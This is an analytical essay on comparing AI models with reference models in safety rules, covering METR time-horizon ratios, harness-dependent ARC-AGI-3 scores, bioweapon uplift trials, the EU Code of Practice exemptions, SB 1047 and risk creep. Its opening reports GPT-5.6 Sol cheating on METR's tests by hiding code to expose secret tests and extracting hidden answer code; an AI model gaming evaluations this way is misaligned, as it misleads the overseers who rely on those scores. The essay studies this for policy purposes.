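In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Suppose a rule capped a new model's time horizon at twice that, and the new model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June.

During the tests, Sol often cheated. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. It calculated the horizon with three different treatments of the cheating attempts:

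| Cheating attempts | Sol's horizon | 95% interval | Ratio to Opus 4.6 | Cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.9 | Passes |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5.9 | Fails |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Over 22 | Fails |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, and by that method Sol passes. This is reasonable for measuring how much legitimate work a model can do, but for a safety limit it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with tasks it never solved. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

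It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That may well be right, but the conclusion is based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, not on the ratio.

Even without the cheating, the result would be uncertain. If we use METR's normal method and treat the reference's horizon as exact, Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours gives a ratio between 0.4 and 3.3. METR's tests contain few tasks long enough to narrow this down. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. METR expects comparisons between models to be only "a bit" more precise than the separate horizons, because two models' results tend to rise and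 fall together on the same tasks.

The reference's horizon is uncertain too. METR has published some of its tasks, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR used only the private ones. A cap of twice the reference would then fall from 24 hours to about 14. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects the difference only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. A fair comparison would also require recalculating the new model's horizon with only the private tasks.

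When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though none of its results had got worse. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and for a model near the limit of the test, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. If the reference model fails a few trivial tasks, the cap for everyone else can therefore be looser.

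### Unequal elicitation

A model's score also depends on *elicitation*, which means the prompting, tools and computing power that testers use to bring out what it can do. If they put more effort into the reference model than into the new one, the new model will look relatively weak and may seem to stay under a capability cap that it actually exceeds. Putting more effort into the new model has the opposite effect.

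ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, showed how large this effect can be in September 2026. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. *ARC Prize's OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model, which ARC Prize published on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test:

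- With the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%.
- With a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%.

Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". If a tester used the standard harness for a new model and OpenAI's features for the reference, they could conclude that the new model was much less capable even if both models were Astra.

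Journalists made an unequal comparison in the opposite direction. TNW's article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but the published gap was too large.

ARC Prize keeps a standard harness so that models are tested the same way, but one harness can suit some models better than others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, which the official harness discarded after every move. Keeping that reasoning and condensing long conversations raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but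 ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its point.

Unequal elicitation can also happen by accident. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model scored 0.355 on a set of AI research tasks, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. On this test alone, Opus 4 would have passed as no more capable than its predecessor, although Anthropic found it better at most AI research and software tasks. One possible reason for the lower score is that Anthropic had written the prompts mainly for the older model. Developers usually know an established model better than a new one, so this kind of error can easily help the new model pass.

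For a safety limit, it makes more sense to compare the models with each running in the best set-up available for it, since a determined user would look for that set-up. This is harder to verify than a comparison with one shared harness, because an outsider can check that two models ran on the same software, but not how hard the developer tried to find the best set-up for each.

### People without the model as the reference

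A safety test can avoid comparing two models by measuring uplift, either as a difference or as a ratio. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked for such trials at seven AI developers and found one only at Anthropic.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes Anthropic's trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Experts from Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

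| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. But scores can't exceed 100%, so if the control group scores *c*, the uplift can't exceed 1/*c*. With a control score of 25%,

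1 / 0.25 = 4

and even a model that helped everyone write a perfect plan would have stayed below 5. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, presumably a gap of 80 percentage points. This was also out of reach, because the largest possible gap was 75 points. Either threshold would have required a control score of 20% or less.

The result depended heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's 63% would have given an uplift of 2.8 instead of 2.53. Anthropic considered 2.53 close enough to the lower threshold that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

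The percentages also measure the quality of a plan rather than its chance of success. According to Anthropic, every participant made critical mistakes. If those mistakes would have made every plan fail, the chance of success was zero in both groups, and the ratio between them is undefined.

### A larger trial with a less certain answer

Grading people's plans does not show whether they could carry them out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

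The main outcome was completion of a sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), so the ratio of the success rates was 0.79. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. If one fewer person in the control group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.99.

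Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group would succeed. Because so few people did, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The control group succeeded too rarely to give a precise ratio. Anthropic had a different problem, because its control group scored too high to leave room for a large ratio.

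Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how low the success rates were, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. The group with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks, which suggests that the AI models helped somewhat.

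Under a cap of 2, whether the model passed would depend on who had the burden of proof. It would pass if a regulator had to show that uplift exceeded 2, because the interval includes lower values, but fail if the developer had to show that uplift was below 2, because the interval extends to 2.62. The first rule would reward developers for running small trials, since these produce wide intervals that make it harder to show that uplift exceeds the cap.

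The result is also specific to mid-2025 models and to people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Forty per cent of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so they may not have got all the help the models could give. Newer models and more skilled users could produce a larger uplift.

### Should the control group have older AI tools?

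Both trials compared AI with the internet alone. Anthropic says it chose the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. But many people now also have AI tools, and some search engines put AI answers above their results. Hong and colleagues had to block these answers to keep the control group free of AI. Even so, four of the group's 76 members reported some use of AI tools for the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

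A study can measure how much AI adds in total by giving the control group no AI, or how much a new model adds to what people already have by giving the control group older AI. Companies' policies can call for either comparison. Jackson and colleagues quote Amazon's limit, which concerns uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Read literally, that phrase includes other companies' public models.

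Anthropic's results show how much the choice matters. If the people with Claude Sonnet 4 had been the control group, the uplift from Opus 4 would have been

63 / 42 = 1.5

instead of 2.5. The highest possible uplift would have been 100/42, or 2.4, so no model could have exceeded even the lower threshold of 2.8. A threshold designed for a control group without AI therefore can't be carried over to one with AI. The choice also affects whether small increases can add up over successive models.

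Participants' behaviour can also bias a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that members of a control group who know they are missing out on AI may become discouraged, which exaggerates the uplift, or try harder to compensate, which reduces it. They may also start using AI informally. Extra effort and secret AI use in the control group both lower the measured uplift, so a developer that wants to show low uplift has little reason to look for them.

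Clearer standards for human comparisons would help. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI models. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the differences reliably, and drew up a checklist for designing and reporting such studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to report the number of participants, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. With that information, a regulator could at least tell whether a low uplift came from a weak model or a control group with good tools.

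## Which AI rules use a reference model, and how?

The European Union compares AI models with one another despite these measurement problems. Its AI Act sets extra duties for the most advanced models. The accompanying code of practice lets a provider (a company that puts a model on the market) skip some of those duties if its model is no riskier than one it already considers safe. Both comparisons affect only how much scrutiny a model gets, not what a company may build. American officials drew up similar comparisons in 2024 and 2025, but neither survived.

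### A definition that moves with the frontier

The extra duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition.

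The reference is whatever the best models can do at the time. Suppose two models share the highest score so far, 100, on a test of dangerous capabilities. If a third then scores 130, the first two no longer match the most advanced model, although they can do as much damage as before. The definition also always covers at least one model, even if no model is dangerous, because the most advanced model matches itself.

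A moving reference is useful for directing attention to new capabilities, which nobody has experience with. It is a poor measure of harm, because a capability doesn't become safe when another model exceeds it. The EU AI Act partly avoids this problem with an absolute threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a model above that threshold stays above it even when later models are more capable.

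### What counts as "similarly safe or safer"?

The Code dates from 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

An appendix to that chapter lets a provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one risk at a time. Providers must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A model can serve as a reference for one of these risks under three conditions:

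- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the provider must also have found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. It assumes it for another company's model only if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces.
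- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all equal to or lower than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
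- No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

The provider must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement errors or gaps in what it knows about the reference.

This test is stricter than a ranking by capability. Suppose a provider judged an older reference model acceptable only because strict safeguards stop people from using its knowledge of biology to make weapons. A new model with the same knowledge and weaker safeguards would fail. A model that could operate laboratory equipment would also fail if the reference could only write text, even if the two had identical scores. Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5 wouldn't be enough to pass, because a model can be weaker overall and still score higher on a benchmark for cyberattacks.

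### What a provider can skip

A provider whose model has this status can skip four things:

- Hiring independent external evaluators for the risk assessment.
- Giving outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Sending the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, which the Code otherwise requires for a provider's most capable models. For this exemption, the model must have the status for every risk the provider has identified.
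- Publishing a summary of its report on the model. If all its models have the status, it needn't publish a summary of its general safety policy either.

The provider still has to evaluate the model itself, decide whether the risks are acceptable, add safeguards and report serious incidents. Its report to the AI Office must explain how the reference and the new model meet their conditions. Samwald and colleagues also mention "reductions" in duties but don't list any. They are probably referring to their general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

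Most of what a provider can skip would have involved outsiders, so people outside the company and the AI Office may not learn which models rely on the status or which references their providers chose. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on these providers in August 2026. Its page on the Code names the signatories but doesn't list any models with the status or any enforcement cases.

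### References that nobody had to assess

A model that was on the market before the Code was published can be a reference model without the full assessment. The provider must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable, but doesn't have to show that they are acceptable.

The best argument for this concession is that people had already used these models without a catastrophe. French transport rules rely on similar evidence but require a reference to have operated for at least two years. The Code has no minimum, so a model released on 9 July 2025 met the date condition after one day.

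A short record is also weak evidence about rare disasters, as it was for the fund that sold insurance. A model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year will almost certainly get through that year without causing one.

The concession matters less over time, because a new model can't be materially stronger than its reference and the best models of mid-2025 are now well behind the frontier. A provider is more likely to use one of them as the reference for a small, cheap model than for its next flagship.

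### Can an exempted model be the next reference?

Suppose a provider puts model A through the full assessment, releases model B as similarly safe to A, and then wants to use B as the reference for model C. Because B came out after the Code, it must have completed the full assessment to serve as a reference, but it skipped the external evaluation.

The rule on external evaluation exempts similarly safe models, so the provider could argue that B completed the assessment by going through every step that applied to it.

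Another passage in the Code, however, suggests that B hasn't completed the full assessment. If a model's reference loses its status and the provider can't find a replacement, the provider must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts of the full" assessment, which implies that the skipped parts belong to the full assessment. That seems the better reading, and under it the provider would have to compare C with A or finish B's assessment first. The Code doesn't settle the question, but the AI Office could, either in guidance or through the taskforce of signatories that it chairs to make application of the Code consistent.

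If B can be a reference, the provider can use the allowance for minor gains twice, once between A and B and again between B and C. Makers of medical devices in the United States can do this with chains of similar products. If every model has to be compared with A, the provider can use the allowance only once.

Even the stricter reading doesn't guarantee that an outsider tested the reference. A provider may go without external evaluators if it has searched for qualified ones and found none, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must account for the extra uncertainty, but the assessment still counts as complete, and the model can become a reference.

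### How much room is there for gaming?

A provider with several safe reference models may choose which one to use, so the riskiest one sets the limit. The provider also writes the criteria it used to judge that model acceptable. The Code requires the provider to justify those criteria and include a safety margin, but it doesn't set one risk level for all providers.

The provider can also use different references for different risks. In this invented example, higher scores mean more dangerous abilities:

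| Model | Cyberattack score | Biological weapons score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 70 | 40 |
| Reference B | 30 | 65 |
| New model | 68 | 62 |

The new model passes when compared with A on cyberattacks and with B on biological weapons, although no earlier model was this good at both. Someone who needed both abilities, perhaps to steal restricted data from a laboratory and then use it, would get more help from the new model than from either reference. The conditions on new scenarios and other differences should rule this out, but only if the provider thinks of this combined use.

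#### Which benchmarks?

Samwald and colleagues don't define "light-weight", but it probably means quick, automated tests, since the exemption is meant to save work. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, which should exclude tests on which nearly every model scores close to 100%. The provider must also run them under the Code's rules for evaluations, which call for a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do.

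It isn't clear whether the provider has to put the same effort into testing the reference, whose scores may come from older tests. A provider has a reason to retest the reference with better tools, which makes the comparison fairer but also raises the limit.

The provider also decides which benchmarks are relevant, and therefore how many there are. The new model has to stay within the limit on *all* of them, so each extra benchmark makes the test harder. Suppose the random error in the difference between two scores is normally distributed, and the provider treats an excess of up to two standard errors (two typical errors) as negligible. If the errors on different benchmarks are independent, the chances of passing are:

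| True ability of the new model | 2 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the reference | 95% | 79% |
| One standard error better on each | 71% | 18% |
| Two standard errors better on each | 25% | 0.1% |

A slightly stronger model would usually pass with two benchmarks and usually fail with ten. A provider that wants the exemption therefore benefits from choosing few benchmarks, and can easily defend that choice when the Code requires something light-weight.

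The safety margin should counter this. To be confident that the new model isn't stronger, the provider would want it to score clearly below the reference. If the margin were two standard errors, an equally capable model would have only a 2% chance of passing each benchmark. The Code doesn't say how wide to make the margin or how it fits with the permission to ignore a negligible excess, so a strict provider and a lenient one could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

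The main protection is that the AI Office receives the provider's full reasoning. Whether that is enough depends on how closely the office reads these reports and whether it asks why the provider left out a particular benchmark or reference.

#### When a reference loses its status

New evidence can disqualify a reference model, for instance if an incident suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. During that time, the new model can stay exempt because it resembles a model that no longer counts as safe. External evaluators need some of those six months, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

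Other duties reduce the danger. The Code lists a serious incident with the reference model as an example of a reason to update the report on a similar model, and the provider must make the update within a reasonable time. If the provider finds that the similar model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must act, restricting or withdrawing that model if necessary. The six-month period applies only to replacing the reference or completing the skipped work.

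### A security exemption tied to open models

Commitment 6 of the Code requires providers to protect their models against theft and unauthorized access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption presumably exists because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

The exemption covers closed models weaker than the downloadable model even if the downloadable model is dangerous, because stealing a weaker model would add little to the existing danger. Commitment 6 doesn't specify how to compare the two models or require a safety margin. It also doesn't specify whether the exemption covers a closed model that is weaker in most ways but better at cyberattacks, even though criminals would want to steal such a model.

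This reference can rise but can hardly fall, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Any developer that publishes a stronger open model reduces the security duties of everyone whose models are weaker. A company could exempt its own weaker models by publishing the parameters of a stronger one, although giving away a valuable model to save on security would rarely make business sense.

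The exemption also covers more than the argument about theft justifies. The security measures under Commitment 6 include checking training data for signs of tampering and guarding against sabotage by employees or by the models themselves. A better open model removes the duty to take these measures, even though someone who secretly alters a model that millions of people use can still do harm that they couldn't do with a downloaded copy.

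Companies can copy both exemptions into their own policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code. In it, the developer promises to give outside evaluators access unless a model is similarly safe or safer, and to maintain strong security unless a better model is available for download. METR says the draft isn't what it would recommend without regulatory requirements, and that it doesn't believe the draft reduces risks to acceptable levels.

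### California's limited duty exemption

A year before the Code, the California Legislature considered a similar exemption in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). As amended that April, the bill would have put safety duties on the developers of "covered models", defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough computation to perform at least as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. Unlike the EU's definition, the second criterion would have covered more models as the technology improved, because its reference was fixed at 2024 performance.

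A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training a covered model. The new model had to perform worse than a reference model on all relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or another model that already had the exemption.

| | EU Code | SB 1047, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
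| When the developer can claim it | Before release | Before training, or after testing the finished model |
| Benchmark scores | Equal or lower, within a negligible error | Lower |
| Exempted model as the next reference | Unclear | Allowed |
| What the developer can skip | External evaluation and some reporting | Most of the bill's safety duties |
| If the basis for the exemption fails | Six months to replace the reference or complete the skipped work | Report an honest error within 30 days of finishing training, and stop operating the model until it complies |

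SB 1047 clearly allowed chains, but they were fairly harmless because each model had to score lower than its reference. Capability could therefore only fall along a chain, as long as the developers used the same benchmarks. To get an exemption for a stronger model, a developer had to train it and then test it directly for hazardous capabilities. If it passed, developers could use it as a reference for weaker models.

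The developer had to certify the basis for its claim under penalty of perjury. It also lost the exemption if it ignored a weakness in its tests that a government body or another developer of a comparable model had already identified. This gave developers a reason to follow one another's findings, which the Code's appendix doesn't do directly.

#### Why legislators removed it

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (June 2024) proposed removing the exemption. The committee objected that developers would certify their own models, and would do so before the models existed. It also argued that exempting some models above the threshold made little sense, because the bill treated all of them as inherently risky.

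The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the exemption a "catch-22" because a developer couldn't test a model without training it, but couldn't train it without first deciding that it qualified. The April text doesn't support this, because the exemption was optional. A developer without it could still train a model if it took precautions such as cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down, and could then claim the exemption after testing. The actual weakness was that a developer claiming the exemption before training had to rely on a prediction. The rule on honest errors was meant to cover predictions that turned out to be wrong.

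Some commentators regretted the change. *Thoughts on SB 1047* argues that it made the bill more costly without improving safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, says that the exemption had dealt well with false positives, since a developer whose model was less capable than others known not to be hazardous only had to point this out. They have a point, because computation is only a proxy for danger, and a sound comparison with a tested model is more direct evidence. But the developer would have run that comparison itself, so the objection to self-certification remains.

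The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also changed a comparison in the bill's definition of danger. The earlier text counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The committee pointed out that this might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's maker could have used a knife instead. The committee's replacement excluded harms from information that was otherwise publicly accessible. The committee admitted that this version also had a gap, because the public information might have come from another advanced AI.

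The legislature passed the bill without the exemption, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### The export rule and the best open model

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that restricted exports of AI chips and, for the first time, of model weights (parameters). Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the controls on weights applied to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. As with Commitment 6, keeping a model from a rival country achieves little if that country can download a better one.

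BIS considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. If "powerful" is measured the same way, the rule set a threshold of

max(10²⁶, computation used for the most powerful open model)

The comparison had no effect as long as every open model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because the rule didn't cover closed models below that level. If somebody published an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, developers could export closed models trained with fewer operations than that.

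The developer of that open model could be in China, one of the countries the rule was meant to hold back. That may be acceptable, since the controls would no longer keep anything from China that it didn't already have. But computation is an imperfect guide to capability. A developer could use an enormous amount of computation inefficiently and publish a mediocre model, which would let American companies export much better closed models trained with less. A developer might also overstate how much computation it had used, and outsiders would struggle to check.

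The comparison was never tested in practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

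## Can risk keep growing while every comparison is passed?

If a rule lets each new system be slightly riskier than the one before it, risk can grow without limit while every system passes. The EU Code may prevent this by requiring a full assessment of any new model that serves as a reference, but many other comparisons have no such requirement.

Suppose each version of a system may be up to 10% riskier than the last. After ten versions, the risk can be

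1.1¹⁰ = 2.59

times what it was at the start. If the rule had compared every version with the original, none could have exceeded 1.1 times the original risk.

A regulator might respond by allowing smaller steps. That achieves almost nothing if developers then take more of them:

| Allowed increase per step | Number of steps | Final risk, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.59 |
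| 5% | 20 | 2.65 |
| 2.5% | 40 | 2.69 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.70 |

For a small step *s* and *n* steps, the total is roughly

(1 + *s*)*ⁿ* ≈ *e^sn*

so it depends on the product of *s* and *n*. The regulator sets *s*, but the developer usually controls *n*. With a cap of 10% per release, a developer that releases twice a year can raise the risk by 21% in a year, and one that releases monthly can more than triple it. A developer that wants to make a system 60% riskier can split the change into five releases.

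Capping the difference slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If a system causes ten deaths a year and each new version is allowed to add one more, the tenth new version can cause 20. If the cap is on the ratio instead, and each version can raise deaths by 10%, the tenth could cause about 26.

Even a cap of "no riskier than the last version" lets risk grow if the tests miss small increases. If evaluators can't detect an increase below 20%, four successive versions that are each 19% riskier than the last will double the risk, and each will pass the comparison.

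These figures are upper limits. Risk grows only if new systems are actually riskier than old ones, and an improvement in one version can offset a decline in another. Medicine has long used chains of comparisons, with mixed results.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

A company can sell many medical devices in the United States by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each one is "substantially equivalent" to a device already cleared for sale, called a predicate. It doesn't have to prove that the new device is safe. The predicate may have reached the market through a comparison with an even earlier device, and these chains can go back to devices on sale before 1976, when Congress created the current system.

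Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. They started from DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip that the FDA cleared through its 510(k) procedure in July 2008 without a clinical study. The hip's ancestry covered 95 devices and more than five decades.

In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. In the ASR family of hips, two metal surfaces rubbed together and released tiny particles into patients' blood, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*.

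Ardaugh and colleagues point out that substantial equivalence means only that a device is at least as safe and effective as its predicate. Many predicates had never been assessed. A manufacturer could also claim equivalence to pieces of earlier devices, so a new combination of old parts could pass. An AI provider can do something similar by comparing one model with different references for different risks.

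Failed devices could also remain references. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains that a device its maker had voluntarily recalled could still be a predicate, as long as the FDA hadn't ordered its removal and no court had ruled against it. A voluntary recall therefore didn't protect patients from new devices that were equivalent to the recalled one.

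Congress intended high-risk devices to go through a stricter procedure that requires clinical data, and it let some use the equivalence route only temporarily. At the end of 2012, 19 types of high-risk device were still using the equivalence route. The FDA closed it to metal-on-metal total hips in 2016.

The ASR XL's ancestry shows that a long series of comparisons can end in a dangerous device. It is weaker evidence that risk rose a little at every step, because it doesn't include each ancestor's failure rate. The device's problems may have come from a single bad design change that the comparison didn't detect.

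In 2007, the year before the FDA cleared the ASR XL, the Australian joint registry had already reported high rates of repeat surgery for a related DePuy hip. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes Ardaugh and colleagues as saying that a clinical trial might have identified the problem, which was evident in the registry after nine months. The registry compared the ASR with all other conventional total hips, whose results doctors knew, rather than with the ASR's predicates.

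### Biocreep

When a treatment already works, it is often wrong to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing treatment. In a *non-inferiority trial*, they try to show that the new drug isn't worse by more than a set margin. Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug if it is cheaper or has milder side effects.

That drug may then become the reference for the next trial. *Biocreep* occurs when a series of such trials ends with the approval of a drug that doesn't work or does harm. Suppose 30 out of 100 patients die without treatment, 20 die with the first drug, and the margin is three extra deaths per 100. If each of the next four drugs is worse than its predecessor by exactly that margin, 32 patients die with the last one, two more than without treatment.

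In *Bio-creep in Non-inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of trials to see how often biocreep would occur. They varied how good the new drugs were, which older drug they were compared with, and how researchers allowed for uncertainty about the older drug's effect. Biocreep was rare in these simulations unless the older drug's effect changed between trials.

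One protection against biocreep is the burden of proof. Researchers usually have to show with 97.5% confidence that the new drug isn't worse by more than the margin. Suppose a trial is large enough to give a drug exactly as good as the old one a 90% chance of passing, and its errors follow a normal distribution:

| True loss compared with the old drug | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
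| Half the margin | 37% |
| The whole margin | 2.5% |

The four successive drugs in the example would all pass only about once in 2.5 million attempts. A drug has to be considerably better than the margin to have a good chance of passing.

This protection fails when the older drug becomes less effective. Suppose the first drug is an antibiotic and bacteria become resistant to it, so 29 out of 100 patients now die with it instead of 20. A new drug with 29 deaths per 100 patients matches it and may well pass, although it barely helps anyone. The trial can't reveal the problem because it has no untreated patients.

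AI looks less favourable than medicine on several of these points. Developers build each model to be more capable than the last, so dangerous abilities tend to increase too, and only better safeguards can offset this. A reference model's risk can also change after its assessment, as people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. And if the evaluator has to prove that a new model is riskier, a small or noisy test makes passing easier instead of harder.

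### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

For AI models, the size of the steps depends on whether the reference includes earlier models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) describes two kinds of reference. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

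Anthropic's 2025 trial on planning a biological attack shows how uplift can exceed a cap even when each new model passes a comparison with the one before it. Suppose a rule had capped uplift at 2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had come out before Claude Opus 4. Sonnet 4 would have passed against the internet with an uplift of 1.7, and Opus 4 would have passed against Sonnet 4 with 1.5. But Opus 4 would have failed against the internet, where its uplift was 2.5.

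Chen and Alaga warn that a shift to post-AI baselines could make each model look incrementally safe while the models together become unacceptably dangerous. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. A reader told that a model adds little risk may therefore not know whether AI as a whole adds little risk or earlier models had already added a lot.

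*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new language model with other available ones can help assess a particular release. But it warns that using existing models as the baseline could make overall risk grow exponentially, as the formula for chained ratios predicts. It especially criticizes developers that justify an open-weights release by comparing it with their own previous one. Each such release permanently raises the reference for the next.

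The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, has the same concern. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for when several models each add a small amount of risk, without any crossing a threshold, until the total is significant. It adds that one irresponsible company could shift the reference for everybody by releasing a risky model. Williams and colleagues think a gradual build-up of risk could go unnoticed, especially if no regulator monitors the total.

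No one has yet measured how far, if at all, risk has crept up, and any such creep would be hard to see. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that developers share no common baseline and that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected. Nobody can add up the increases that companies report if each measures from a different starting point.

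### Dated references in company policies

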